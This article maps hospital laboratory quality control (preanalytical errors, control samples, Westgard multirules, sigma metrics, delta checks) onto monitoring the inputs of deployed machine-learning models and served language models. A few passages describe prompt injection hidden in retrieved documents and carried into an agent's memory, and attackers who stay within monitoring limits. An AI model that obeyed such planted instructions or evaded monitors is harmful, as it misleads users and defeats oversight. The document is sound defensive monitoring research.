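# Laboratory quality control methods for checking the inputs of deployed AI models

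## What laboratories check and what a deployed model takes in

Medical laboratories use quality control to try to find wrong results before a clinician acts on them. Staff measure samples whose value they already know, follow running averages of patients' results, compare a new result with the same patient's last one, and reject specimens that are clotted, too small or badly labelled. They need these checks because an analyser will usually produce a number even when the specimen is unsuitable.

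A deployed machine-learning model is in much the same position. It calculates an answer from whatever reaches it, and the answer often looks normal even when a field is missing, a unit has changed or the record belongs to another patient. An input is anything the model acts on, such as a data record, an image, a sensor reading, a prompt, a retrieved document or the result of a software tool. A few medical research groups have begun to use methods from hospital quality control to check these inputs.

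### One specimen, three phases

Suppose a doctor on a hospital ward orders a potassium test. A nurse identifies the patient, draws the blood, labels the tube and sends it to the laboratory, which registers the tube, spins it in a centrifuge and loads it on the analyser. These steps all belong to the preanalytical phase. The analytical phase is the measurement. In the postanalytical phase, the laboratory reviews and releases the result, and the doctor interprets it and tells the patient. *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors* (van Moll, Egberts and colleagues, 2023) sorts incidents at a Dutch teaching hospital using a list of 36 steps, from a delayed order to a result that never reaches the patient.

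Most errors that laboratories record occur before the analysis. In *Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors* (2025), Lin counted 87,317 errors among 37.7 million results from one core laboratory between January 2022 and May 2023. Of these, 98.4% arose before the analysis, 0.5% during it and 1.1% after it. The count combined interventions by technologists at the bench, incident reports from hospital staff and automated reports from the laboratory's information system. Haemolysis, the rupture of red blood cells, which spills their contents into the serum, made up 69.6% of all errors. When haemolysis is excluded, 94.6% of errors arose before the analysis, 1.7% during it and 3.7% after it.

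The Dutch figures are less lopsided. Among 327 voluntary incident reports from 2017 and 2018, van Moll and colleagues placed 77.1% before the analysis, 13.5% during it and 8.0% after it. People voluntarily report only the errors they notice and think worth writing down, which probably favours serious and unusual ones. Major or disastrous consequences followed 10 of the 252 preanalytical errors (4%), 8 of the 44 analytical ones (18%) and 7 of the 26 postanalytical ones (27%). These numbers are small, but van Moll and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: an early error often just stops or delays the test, while a late one tends to go unnoticed until someone has treated the patient based on it.

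The clearest example of how much the definition of an error matters comes from a haematology laboratory in Ethiopia. *Assessment of Clinical Hematology Laboratory Performance Using Sigma Metrics and Associated Factors* (Mulatie, Ebrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a checklist review of 12,402 test requests, which found 77.9% of errors before the analysis, 2.4% during it and 19.8% after it. About nine in ten of the preanalytical errors were defects on the request form, such as a missing signature or date, and the clinical history was missing from every form. Without the form defects, the preanalytical share drops to about a quarter and two thirds of the errors fall after the analysis, so the 77.9% figure does not clearly confirm the Dutch result.

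So the ranking is fairly robust, unlike the percentages. The analyser still needs checking even though analytical errors are a small share of the total, for two reasons. Westgard (2014), in *Another look at Italian Laboratory Error Rates, 2014*, complained that laboratories worldwide had generalised from a single Italian study of 1997 and treated analytical errors as negligible. And according to van Moll and colleagues, most errors in the 1980s were analytical, and automation, standardised tests and better quality control brought the number down, so the share is small partly because of these controls.

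Some errors are hardly ever counted. An Australian monitoring programme that covered 55.3 million collection episodes and 1.5 million incidents in 2024 has a category for what laboratories call wrong blood in tube, where the specimen's label and request form match but the blood belongs to someone else. Jayanetti, Roxby and Badrick warn in *Key incidents identified by the Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia* (2026) that the true rate may exceed the reported one, because laboratories seldom have any way to detect the error.

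### Testing the process and testing the specimen

A control sample is material with a known expected value that staff measure as if it came from a patient. If the value falls outside the control limits, which the laboratory sets in advance, staff stop and look for the cause. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* (Gruber, Hausch and Mueller, 2024) explains that on analysers that run continuously, a control shows only how well the method performs at the moment of the control. The next scheduled control may therefore miss a clot that blocked the pipette for one specimen, whereas a bad calibration stays until somebody corrects it.

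A control sample also enters the process late, because it comes from a supplier's vial rather than a patient. Its result can therefore be perfect even when patient samples have been drawn from the wrong person, mislabelled at the bedside or diluted with fluid from a drip.

Laboratories also check individual specimens. The 2020 review *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* recommends automated assessment of haemolysis, icterus (a high level of bilirubin) and lipaemia (a high level of fat). All three can distort a measurement, and an instrument can detect them beforehand. A delta check compares a new result with the same patient's previous one and raises an alarm if the change is too large. According to the Croatian recommendations in *Post-analytical laboratory work* (2019), an alarm means either that the patient's condition has changed or that the specimen has a problem that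 earlier controls missed. The later Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (2025) identifies mixed-up specimens and dilution by intravenous fluid as the preanalytical errors that delta checks find most often.

The two kinds of test are easy to confuse because the same data can serve both. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (2026) describes a method that tracks the share of delta checks that fail. One failure points to one patient or one tube, but if failures suddenly multiply across many patients, the analyser is the more likely cause. Combining the results over time turns a check on the specimen into a check on the process.

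### Where the checks would sit around a model

In a conventional model pipeline, data come from a source such as an electronic health record, code converts them into features (the model's input variables), the model calculates a score, and a user reads it on a screen. The source and the feature code correspond to the preanalytical phase of laboratory testing, the model to the analyser, and the user's screen to the postanalytical phase.

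The counterpart of a control sample is a known-answer input, a fixed test case that engineers send through the live system knowing how it should be processed. It tests only the steps after the point where they insert it. A raw record inserted at the source tests both the feature code and the model, while ready-made features test only the model, which is the part least likely to change if nobody alters it after release.

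A check that uses a fixed test record can still miss changes in the live data. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes Control Tower, a Mayo Clinic model that estimates which inpatients need palliative care. One of its features was troponin, a blood test for heart damage, and the team saw troponin tests gradually disappear from the data. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the clinical practice had adopted a new laboratory code that was not in the training data and that the pipeline did not recognise. A fixed test record with the old code would still have passed.

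Checks on single inputs belong earlier in the pipeline, at two points. The first check, between the source and the feature code, tests whether the field is present and in the right unit. The second, just before the model, tests whether the value is plausible and consistent with the patient's previous value.

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. In each round the model receives a prompt, perhaps documents retrieved by a search, tool results, and its memory, which consists of notes from earlier rounds. Each of these arrives by its own route and needs its own specimen check. For a retrieved document, the obvious things to verify are its source and version. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) treats document control as an essential part of any laboratory system that relies on retrieval. For a tool result, the check might cover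 the format and unit, and for memory, the changes since the last saved state. A known-answer input for an agent would be a complete task with fixed documents and tool replies.

A deployed model, the equivalent of the laboratory's analyser, can change suddenly when its commercial provider updates it. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, cite a test that in effect used radiology examination questions as a control sample. GPT-4 was given the same questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time.

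### Isolated and sustained, accidental and deliberate

An isolated fault affects one specimen or one input. In a laboratory, an example is wrong blood in tube. For a model, it might be a single record with a default placeholder instead of a measurement.

A sustained fault affects everything after it begins. *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* reports a laboratory case in which a new batch of reagent shifted creatinine results but the control samples did not show the shift. The lost troponin code is the same kind of fault in a model's inputs.

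Whether a fault is sustained or isolated determines what a check has to examine. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that examining observations one by one will typically not reveal a sustained shift, since each value may be unremarkable on its own. The check has to examine the observations together. Detecting an isolated fault means looking for outliers. Guan and colleagues similarly distinguish shifts in the distribution, which they associate with gradual decline, from anomalous single inputs, which can make a model fail at once. But a sustained shift can also begin abruptly, as when a unit of measurement changes.

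Drift is any change over time in the distribution of a model's inputs, and even sustained drift is not always a fault. For example, when a hospital opens a maternity ward, its inputs will drift considerably even if every record is correct.

Most faults are accidents, like a mislabelled tube or an unmapped code, but some are deliberate. A person facing a drug test may hand in someone else's urine, and an attacker may craft an image so that a model misreads it. Deliberate faults can also be sustained. A hostile instruction hidden in a document, known as prompt injection, can affect every query that retrieves the document until someone removes it, and an agent that copies the instruction into its memory carries it into later tasks. The laboratory's statistics are based on the assumption that errors do not adapt to the control limits, but an attacker who knows the limits can stay inside them.

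### How to tell whether a check is any good

*Sensitivity* is the share of faults that raise an alarm. *Specificity* is the share of sound specimens or inputs that raise no alarm. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound specimens or inputs that do raise one, which equals 1 − specificity. In the literature on control samples, sensitivity is called the probability of error detection, and the false alarm rate is called the probability of false rejection.

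The person who has to respond to an alarm cares most about the *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that point to a real error. With prevalence for the proportion of specimens or inputs that are faulty, the formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Positive predictive value is low when faults are rare. In the Australian programme, four fifths of the results submitted showed 28 or fewer cases of wrong blood in tube per 100,000 episodes. If the true figure is 28 and each episode counts as one specimen, a check with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would catch 25 of the 28 cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 2.5%. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to about 100 but raise the predictive value to only 20%.

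The same arithmetic applies to real detectors, such as the machine-learning detector of wrong blood in tube that Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad discuss. At a simulated low prevalence, its positive predictive value ranged from 0.01 to 0.75, depending on where the developers set the alarm threshold. A headline accuracy figure is a poor guide to how much work such a detector will create.

*Detection delay* is the time, or the number of results or inputs, between the start of a fault and the alarm. It applies to sustained faults; for an isolated fault, all that matters is whether the alarm comes before anyone uses the result. Delay, sensitivity and false alarms trade off against each other. *Comparative study on the quality control effectiveness of AI-PBRTQC and traditional PBRTQC* (2024) tracked total thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, with a weighted running average of patient results. With a weight of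 0.03 on the newest result, the method detected 81% of errors after 8 results, with no false alarms. With a weight of 0.05, it detected 92% after 3 results, with a false positive rate of 2.6%.

A false alarm rate also needs a denominator, such as all specimens or daily controls. At a rate of one per cent, false alarms would be a heavy burden for a large laboratory that checked every specimen, but would occur only about four times a year with one control a day.

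### Two proposals to borrow hospital quality control

Feng and colleagues argue explicitly for the transfer. They want hospitals to set up units for what they call AI-QI, quality assurance and improvement for algorithms, in which clinicians, statisticians, IT staff and model developers work together. The main tool is the control chart, which plots a statistic over time with limits that trigger an alarm. A unit could chart a model's inputs, the outcomes it predicts, or the relationship between the two. Inputs are attractive to chart because they are available immediately. In a simulation of a model that predicts low blood pressure, one new patient was added at each step. They introduced a change at step 30, and the alarm came at step 35, five patients later.

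They acknowledged that the methods do not transfer fully. Control charts come from manufacturing, where data are far more uniform and engineers control how they collect them. With very many input variables, traditional charts raise too many false alarms or miss real changes. Outcomes may arrive months late, though checking the model against an earlier outcome, such as survival after 5 days instead of 30, partly solves this. A useful model also changes the outcomes used to evaluate it. If it warns of low blood pressure and staff give fluids that keep the pressure up, the warning may look wrong even if it was right. The better the model works, the faster its measured performance will seem to decay. The cleanest statistical solution would be to withhold predictions for a random subset of patients, which raises ethical questions.

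Faust and colleagues describe the routine monitoring of Control Tower, a model with 126 features that receives about 80,000 calls a day. The team had planned to collect true outcomes, but this needed a separate data pipeline and other work took priority. They instead monitored the distribution of the model's scores, the distribution of each feature against the training data, the proportion of missing values and the number of calls per day. Four people took monthly turns checking the platform every Monday and Thursday, and each check usually took 5 to 10 minutes.

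These checks take little effort, and they kept the model in use. But a fault that begins just after the Thursday check could go undetected for four days, or some 320,000 calls. The platform coloured a feature red when a statistical test found a change at the 5% level; with 126 features, about six would turn red on average even if nothing had changed. The team therefore relied on judgement and email discussion, and they acknowledge that one member may dismiss a 5% shift that another wants to act on at once. They suggest using control charts to set the tolerance beforehand.

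Most entries in their error log concern the infrastructure around the model, such as a database that stopped responding during its nightly refresh, an expired certificate, and a restructured table of diagnosis codes. The log is a convenience sample of 14 entries from email chains, so it can't be used to estimate error rates. But most of the recorded problems began before the model ran, just as most laboratory errors begin before the measurement.

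Both groups use charts and statistics of live data, and neither sends known cases through the system. This is surprising, because a known case would avoid the two difficulties with outcomes that Feng and colleagues describe, since its correct answer is known in advance and no doctor treats it. The table pairs the main laboratory techniques with their candidate counterparts by their position in the process, which does not guarantee that they perform equally well.

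| Laboratory technique | Candidate counterpart for a model or agent | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Control sample with control limits | Known-answer input sent through the live system | The process |
| Running average of patient results | Running statistics of features, scores or missing values | The process |
| Delta check | Comparison with the previous input from the same patient, customer or sensor | The single input |
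| Specimen check (haemolysis, clotting, volume, label) | Check of format, unit, completeness, source and resemblance to the training data | The single input |
| Autoverification: rules release most results and hold the flagged ones for a person | Rules that pass most inputs or answers and hold the flagged ones for a person | The single input and its result |

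## Control samples, multirule limits and known-answer inputs

Laboratories use control charts to decide how far a control sample's result may stray from the expected value before work stops. Chang and Ghafariasl (2025), in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*, trace these charts to 1924, when Walter Shewhart drew them for an AT&T production facility. In 1950 Levey and Jennings described their use in the clinical laboratory, and the laboratory version is still named after them.

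To set up a Levey-Jennings chart, staff repeatedly measure the same control material while the method is working normally, then calculate the mean and standard deviation (SD). They plot each later measurement in time order on a chart with horizontal lines at the mean and at 1, 2 and 3 SD on either side. *Internal quality control* (Westgard, 2003) describes the principle as comparing a process's performance with what is expected under stable operation.

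Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Practical application of the patient data-based quality control method* that a hospital in Chengdu, China, checked its potassium measurements once a day with controls at two concentrations. The lower control had a mean of 4.0 mmol/L and an SD of 0.04, so its 2 SD limits were 3.92 and 4.08 and its 3 SD limits were 3.88 and 4.12. The higher control had a mean of 7.5 and an SD of 0.03. Dividing each result's deviation from the mean by the control's SD puts both controls on one scale, so 4.10 on the lower control and 7.575 on the higher one are both 2.5 SD above the mean.

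Control limits are estimates. Ricós, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues (2022), in *Internal quality control*, recommend basing them on at least 10 to 20 measurements over as many days and updating them after 6 to 12 months. An SD calculated from 20 measurements has a standard error of about 16%, so a nominal 2 SD limit could easily be 1.7 or 2.3 true SDs from the mean.

### The rules of 1981

When a method's random error grows, for example because of bubbles in a pipette, its results scatter more widely around the same mean. A systematic error, or shift, moves the mean itself, for example after a bad calibration. A single limit on single measurements does not distinguish the two very well, so in 1981 Westgard and colleagues published a set of rules that also take into account which side of the mean the controls fall on. Factories already had similar rules, the Western Electric rules of 1958.

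The shorthand gives the number of measurements and then the limit. A run is the group of patient specimens that a set of control results covers. The table below gives James Westgard's definitions of the rules from *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, and the last column adds the type of error each rule mainly detects.

| Rule | Alarm when | Mainly responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | One control is more than 2 SD from the mean | Either type; in 1981 only a warning |
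| 1-3s | One control is more than 3 SD from the mean | Random error or a large shift |
| 2-2s | Two consecutive controls are beyond the same 2 SD limit | A shift |
| R-4s | Within one run, one control is above +2 SD and another below −2 SD | Random error |
| 4-1s | Four consecutive controls are beyond the same 1 SD limit | A shift |
| 10-x | Ten consecutive controls are on the same side of the mean | A small, lasting shift |

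In the original procedure, when a control result was more than 2 SD from the mean, staff checked the other rules and rejected the run only if it broke one of them. Staff can apply most of the rules across both control materials and across successive runs. R-4s applies only within a run, because a shift in the method between days could put two controls on opposite sides of the mean.

The Chengdu laboratory read a 1-3s alarm as random error and a 2-2s alarm as systematic error. On that basis, its controls detected three random and five systematic errors in four months. This is a simplification, because a systematic shift of 4 SD would push most controls past the 3 SD limit at once and trigger a 1-3s alarm. Zhang and colleagues report no cause for any of the eight alarms, so none is a confirmed fault.

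The rules have changed since 1981. Computers can apply all of them to every result, so they don't need a warning rule to start the inspection. Westgard QC, a training company, now says that the 2 SD limit is not part of the rules even as a warning. Advice on the 4-1s and 10-x rules has varied. In Westgard QC's *FAQ's about Multirule QC*, a reader points out that the 1981 paper uses them to reject runs, whereas a later book suggests treating them as prompts for preventive maintenance, to reduce false rejections.

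### What each limit catches and what it costs

If the errors of a control follow a normal distribution, a sound measurement falls outside 2 SD with a probability of 4.55% and outside 3 SD with a probability of 0.27%. For N independent controls, each with probability p of exceeding the limit, the chance that at least one exceeds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With two controls, 2 SD limits reject 8.9% of sound runs (1 − 0.9545²), and 3 SD limits reject about 0.5%. The false rejection rate for 2 SD limits rises with more controls, to about 14% with three and almost 18% with four, according to Westgard.

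If a faulty calibration raises every result by 2 SD (0.08 mmol/L for the lower potassium control), the upper 3 SD limit is only 1 SD above the new mean. Each control then has a 15.9% probability of exceeding the limit. At least one of the two does so in 29% of runs, so the laboratory would release about seven runs in ten. The 2 SD limit would catch the same shift in 75% of runs, but it would also raise false alarms in 8.9% of fault-free runs.

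The 2-2s rule recovers part of the difference while adding only about one false rejection per thousand sound runs. Two controls that both land between 2 and 3 SD from the mean on the same side pass the 1-3s rule but break 2-2s. After a 2 SD shift, each control has a 34.1% chance of landing in that band, so both do in 11.6% of runs, and detection rises from 29% to 41%. The table gives the results for two independent, normally distributed controls in the first run after a fault.

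| Rules | Sound run rejected | 2 SD shift caught | Doubled SD caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2s as a rejection rule | 8.9% | 75% | 53% |
| 1-3s | 0.5% | 29% | 25% |
| 1-3s and 2-2s | 0.6% | 41% | 27% |
| 1-3s, 2-2s and R-4s | 0.7% | 41% | 28% |

R-4s adds very little here. When the scatter doubles, two controls are as likely to fall on the same side of the mean as on opposite sides, so 2-2s and R-4s contribute equally. R-4s is useful mostly for diagnosis, because a shift almost never triggers it.

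A shift persists, so later runs can also detect it. By the end of the second run, 3 SD limits alone have a 50% chance of detecting the 2 SD shift. Adding the 2-2s and R-4s rules within each run and the 4-1s rule across both raises this to 77%, with a 1.6% chance of a false alarm in two sound runs. The 2 SD limits reach 94%, but have a 17% chance of a false alarm in two sound runs. None of these rules detects small shifts well. Over five runs after a 1 SD shift, 3 SD limits have a 21% chance of raising an alarm and the 10-x rule has an 18% chance. For shifts of this size, Chang and Ghafariasl recommend CUSUM and EWMA charts, which accumulate evidence over many measurements.

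Parvin (1993), in *New Insight into the Comparative Power of Quality-Control Rules*, showed that such figures can be calculated from statistical theory, without simulation, for rules that use data from a single run. *Comparison of quality-control rules used in clinical chemistry laboratories* recalculates the multirule scheme and finds an error in a fundamental formula that Westgard and colleagues published in 1977.

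### Allowable error and the sigma metric

Westgard advises laboratories to aim to detect at least 90% of medically important errors, with at most 5% false rejections. Laboratories can't use the SD to define which errors are medically important, because it measures the method's variation rather than how accurate results must be for patients. An imprecise method has a large SD and therefore wide control limits, so it can pass every control while producing results that mislead doctors.

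Laboratories therefore define an *allowable total error*, the largest deviation from the true value that they will accept in a result. Ricós and colleagues list three ways to choose it. The best would be the effect of errors on patients, but this is hard to establish. Most laboratories that choose on principle use natural biological variation, and where that is unknown they fall back on the best performance that current methods achieve. The sigma metric then relates the allowable error to the method's performance:

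sigma = (allowable total error − |bias|) ÷ coefficient of variation

Bias is the average deviation from the true value, and the coefficient of variation is the SD as a percentage of the mean. For the lower potassium control, the coefficient of variation is 0.04 ÷ 4.0 = 1%. If the bias were also 1% and the laboratory allowed a total error of 6%, sigma would be (6 − 1) ÷ 1 = 5. A sigma of 5 means that five SDs fit between the method's current average and the point where a result becomes unacceptable.

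A high sigma makes quality control easy because only a large shift does harm. A common yardstick is the shift that pushes 5% of results past the allowable error, which is (sigma − 1.65) SD. At sigma 5 this shift is 3.35 SD, and two controls with 3 SD limits catch it in 87% of runs. At sigma 3 it is only 1.35 SD, and the same limits catch it in 10% of runs. Adding the 2-2s rule raises that to 14%, and even 2 SD limits catch it in only 45%. With two controls in a single run, no rule in the set brings a low-sigma method near the 90% target. Such a method needs more controls, more frequent controls or a second kind of monitoring.

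Sigma depends heavily on the allowable error. If the laboratory in the example allowed 4% instead of 6%, sigma would drop from 5 to 3. In one of the *Poster Abstracts* (2025) from the EuroMedLab congress in Brussels, the same analyte scored as world-class or unacceptable depending on the quality specification, and the recommended control rules changed too. Ricós and colleagues let a laboratory with a single method set bias to zero if the aim is only to detect changes, which would raise sigma in the example from 5 to 6.

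### What laboratories do

Many laboratories still use 2 SD control limits, which Westgard has argued against for decades. *2025 Great Global QC Survey Results* (Sten Westgard, 2025) reports more than 1,280 responses, 440 of them from the United States and Puerto Rico. Of these laboratories, 52% used 2 SD limits on all tests, down from 59% in 2021, and 80% used them on at least some. More than 83% used Westgard rules, so many evidently combine the two. *Quality standards and internal quality control practices in medical laboratories* (Wheeler, Blasutig and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier survey of national member societies by the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC), which had similar results. According to Westgard QC's summary, laboratories worldwide usually measure two levels of control every 24 hours, and a quarter use 2 SD rules alone.

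A third of the laboratories in the 2025 survey had a control out of limits at least once a day, up from 22.7% in 2021. Westgard finds this disturbing, but the limits alone could explain much of it. A laboratory that runs 20 tests a day, with two independent controls each and 2 SD limits, has an 84% chance each day of at least one false alarm if all its methods are perfect. The comparison with 2021 is also weak because American laboratories made up a larger share of the 2025 survey. The survey had support from Thermo Fisher's MAS, a brand of control material.

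Staff who see many false alarms learn to repeat the control. In 2025, 75% of laboratories did so, up from 68%, and just over 5% kept repeating until the control came back within limits. Repeating once is less harmful than it sounds. With a single control and 2 SD limits, if staff stop only after two failures, false alarms fall from 4.6% to 0.2% and detection of a 2 SD shift falls from 50% to 25%. A plain 3 SD limit would give 0.3% and 16%. If staff keep repeating until the control passes, each attempt has an even chance of missing a 2 SD shift, and after four repeats they would detect only 3% of such shifts. Software engineers do the same when they rerun an unreliable automated test until it passes.

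In the 2025 survey, 6.9% of laboratories regularly sent out results despite a failed control, down from more than 10% in 2021.

Recent guidance keeps control charts but calls for more planning. The 2022 edition of ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, requires control procedures that verify that results are of the intended quality for clinical decisions. It also advises laboratories to avoid changing control material on the same day as the reagent or calibrator, because they could not then tell which change had shifted the results. The IFCC's 2025 recommendations for applying the standard retain Westgard rules and sigma metrics. They also call for laboratories to decide how many patient specimens they may run between controls, considering the clinical importance of the test and whether staff can repeat it.

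James Westgard (2025), in *2025 IFCC Recommendations for IQC*, welcomes this but complains that the fashion is to abolish the rules, the charts, sigma metrics and conventional controls. He is not a neutral party. The technical argument is largely about bias. Metrologists, who specialise in measurement, hold that laboratories should eliminate or correct bias and then estimate only the remaining uncertainty. Supporters of total error include bias in the allowance for error because some always remains. The dispute matters for the daily decision to stop or continue mainly because it affects how wide the limits should be.

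### Whether the premises hold for a model's inputs

The calculations above rest on four assumptions, none of which holds perfectly even in a laboratory: the control's expected reading is known, the control behaves like a patient's specimen, errors are independent and roughly normal, and someone has specified how large an error is tolerable.

A control's known value usually comes from its past readings or from the results other laboratories get with the same instrument. A chart based on a method's own past readings detects change, but not an error that was there from the start. Live inputs to a model have no known value, because nobody knows what the next patient's potassium should be. A known value is much easier to establish for a test record sent through the code that prepares the model's features. If that code is deterministic, an engineer can work out the correct features by hand and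 the SD is zero, so any difference should trigger an alarm.

A control is *commutable* if it responds to a method as patients' specimens do. Manufacturers stabilise their controls and add substances to reach the desired concentrations, which may make the material react differently. For example, the new reagent lot described in the previous section shifted patients' creatinine results but left the controls unchanged. Ricós and colleagues report that some organisations avoid this problem by freezing untreated human samples at −80 °C, but that it is difficult to prepare enough for daily use. In *Clustering of patient-derived laboratory data*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed up alerts from a system that monitors patients' blood counts at seven Chinese hospitals. Of 52 confirmed alerts, 37 came without any signal from the control samples. They attribute this to slow drifts too small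 to cross the control limits and to differences between the control material and patients' specimens. Because they started from patient-based alerts, the count excludes faults that only the controls would have caught.

Test inputs for models have the same weakness. A synthetic patient with every field filled in and every code up to date may never reach the branches of the program that handle messy records. The closest equivalent to a frozen human sample would be a real past record, de-identified and replayed. It would be more realistic, but it goes out of date, as the lost troponin code at the Mayo Clinic shows.

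Independence is doubtful in laboratories because staff often measure two controls minutes apart on the same instrument, and their errors move together. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the 2-2s rule would reject 4.6% of sound runs instead of 0.1%. *Mean and variance quality control for multiple correlated levels* proposes a chart for correlated controls, which also helps staff trace the source of an alarm. Live model inputs usually suit such rules even less well. Successive values from the same ward or sensor resemble each other, many variables are heavily skewed, and some are only yes or no. Chang and Ghafariasl describe two remedies for dependence in time. One is to keep only every tenth observation, which weakens the dependence but makes the chart react ten times more slowly, and may not work. The other is to forecast each value from the previous ones and chart only the forecast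 errors.

The dependence between inputs is stronger for language models. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that prompts, answers, retrieved documents and feedback form a single dependent process, since users adapt their questions to what they have just read. If so, successive inputs cannot reasonably be treated as independent, even approximately. This is a position paper without detection rates, but its argument is a reason to use fixed test prompts, whose content and timing do not depend on earlier answers.

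The remaining premise is the allowable error, which a model team could also set for its inputs. The team could shift one feature in a set of stored records by 1%, then 2% and so on, until the model's recommendations change for an unacceptable number of patients. The size of that shift would serve as the allowable error. Without it, the limits on a chart of inputs reflect only how much the data vary. Ricós and colleagues say that when laboratories set limits this way, their controls guarantee "an unknown arbitrary level of quality".

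### A hundred features at once

Even if all four premises held, monitoring many features at once would produce frequent false alarms. If a team monitors 100 independent features, each with 3 SD limits, the chance of at least one false alarm in a single check is 1 − 0.9973^100, or about 24%. A team that checks every hour would get false alarms at nearly six checks a day, on average. With 2 SD limits, a false alarm would be almost certain at every check.

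Laboratories had the same problem when analysers began to run many tests on each specimen, and Westgard found that 2 SD limits rejected too many runs in that setting. The simplest remedy is to widen the limits. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, each of the 100 features would need limits of about 3.5 SD. But a 2 SD shift in one feature would then raise an alarm in only 7% of checks, compared with 16% with 3 SD limits.

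Another remedy is to combine the features into one number. The most common choice is Hotelling's T²:

T² = (x − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current values, μ the list of their means, and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances, which records how the features vary together. T² measures how far the current values are from their means while allowing for these relationships, so it can detect an unusual combination of individually ordinary values. One T² chart can replace separate charts for 100 features, but Σ then contains 5,050 different numbers, and Chang and Ghafariasl warn that estimating them takes a great deal of baseline data. Analysts often compress the features into a few components first. T² is also insensitive to small shifts, like its single-variable counterpart.

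Known-answer records avoid this problem when the code is deterministic. Their results don't vary randomly, so comparing 100 features with their expected values produces no more chance alarms than comparing one.

### Known records in a feature pipeline

To copy the laboratory's routine, a team could write a few synthetic records, work out the correct features for each, and insert the records as far upstream as possible, ideally in the source database. Just as laboratories use a normal and an abnormal control, one record might contain unremarkable values, another very high ones, a third several missing fields, and a fourth a result in a different unit. The team would have to mark the records so that they never reached a clinician's list or the next set of training data. The marked records must still go through the same processing as real ones, or they would no longer test it.

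Such a record would reveal a broken unit conversion, a table that no longer loads, a renamed column or a software update that handles missing values differently. The IFCC's question about how many specimens may pass between controls becomes one about how many calls may pass between test records. At the 80,000 calls a day of the Mayo Clinic's Control Tower, an hourly test record would leave at most about 3,300 calls between the start of a detectable fault and the next test. The ISO advice to change one thing at a time also applies, because a team that edits its test records in the same release as the feature code cannot tell which change caused a difference.

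A drawback of the zero SD is that every deliberate improvement to the code also triggers the alarm, and someone must then decide whether to approve new expected values. If the team routinely approves them without review, it is doing much the same as the laboratories that repeat a control until it passes.

### Fixed prompts for a served language model

A company that builds on a language model often reaches it through an endpoint, an address on a provider's servers. The provider can update the model, compress it to save money or change its hidden instructions without telling customers. Researchers have sent fixed prompts to such endpoints and measured how well this detects changes and how much it costs.

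*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial endpoints with answers from a reference copy of the same model. Its test measures the distance between the two sets of texts. With about 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a range of deliberate distortions with a median power (sensitivity) of 77.4%. Of 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Because the published weights serve as a reference, this method can find an endpoint that was wrong from the start. Closed models offer no such reference, so customers can only compare current answers with earlier ones. *You've Changed* (2025) did this by comparing the distributions of linguistic features in large samples of text, and also detected changes caused by subtle prompt injection attacks.

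Large samples cost money if the test runs every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller test, in which the prompt is the single letter "x" and the reply is one token (a word or part of a word). Some endpoints also return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each of the leading candidates for that token. These numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests and tests whether the averages have changed.

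The comparison of methods used 290 altered versions of five open models, made by further training, removing weights or adding noise. The table lists the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher alarm score than an unchanged one; guessing gives 0.5. Costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What it sends | AUC | Cost per year |
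|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | One letter, for a one-token reply | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Exam questions | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality test | 25 prompts, for 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The exam questions come closest to a control sample with a true value, and they performed respectably. Log probability tracking may not be more accurate, since the two methods' confidence intervals overlap, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. It could detect a single step of further training. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of training that changes the weights much less.

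An AUC does not measure how many alarms will be false in use. The team also monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. An hourly check runs 8,760 times a year, so very few checks will coincide with a real change. If the statistic were normally distributed and the checks independent, 3 SD limits would produce about 24 false alarms per endpoint per year, against less than one real change. The team set its limit at 12 SD above the running average and also required the change to be of a minimum size.

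Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. Two of the providers the team contacted did not answer. Two others declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects changes to a model using only the text of its answers. The team developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter returned log probabilities. B3IT uses prompts for which two possible first tokens have almost the same probability. At temperature zero, a model should always return its most probable token, but when two are nearly tied, rounding and server load affect which one it returns, so the result varies between requests. Even a very small change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which only one of the two tokens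 appears. To find such prompts, the method sends random short inputs three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. For most endpoints, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

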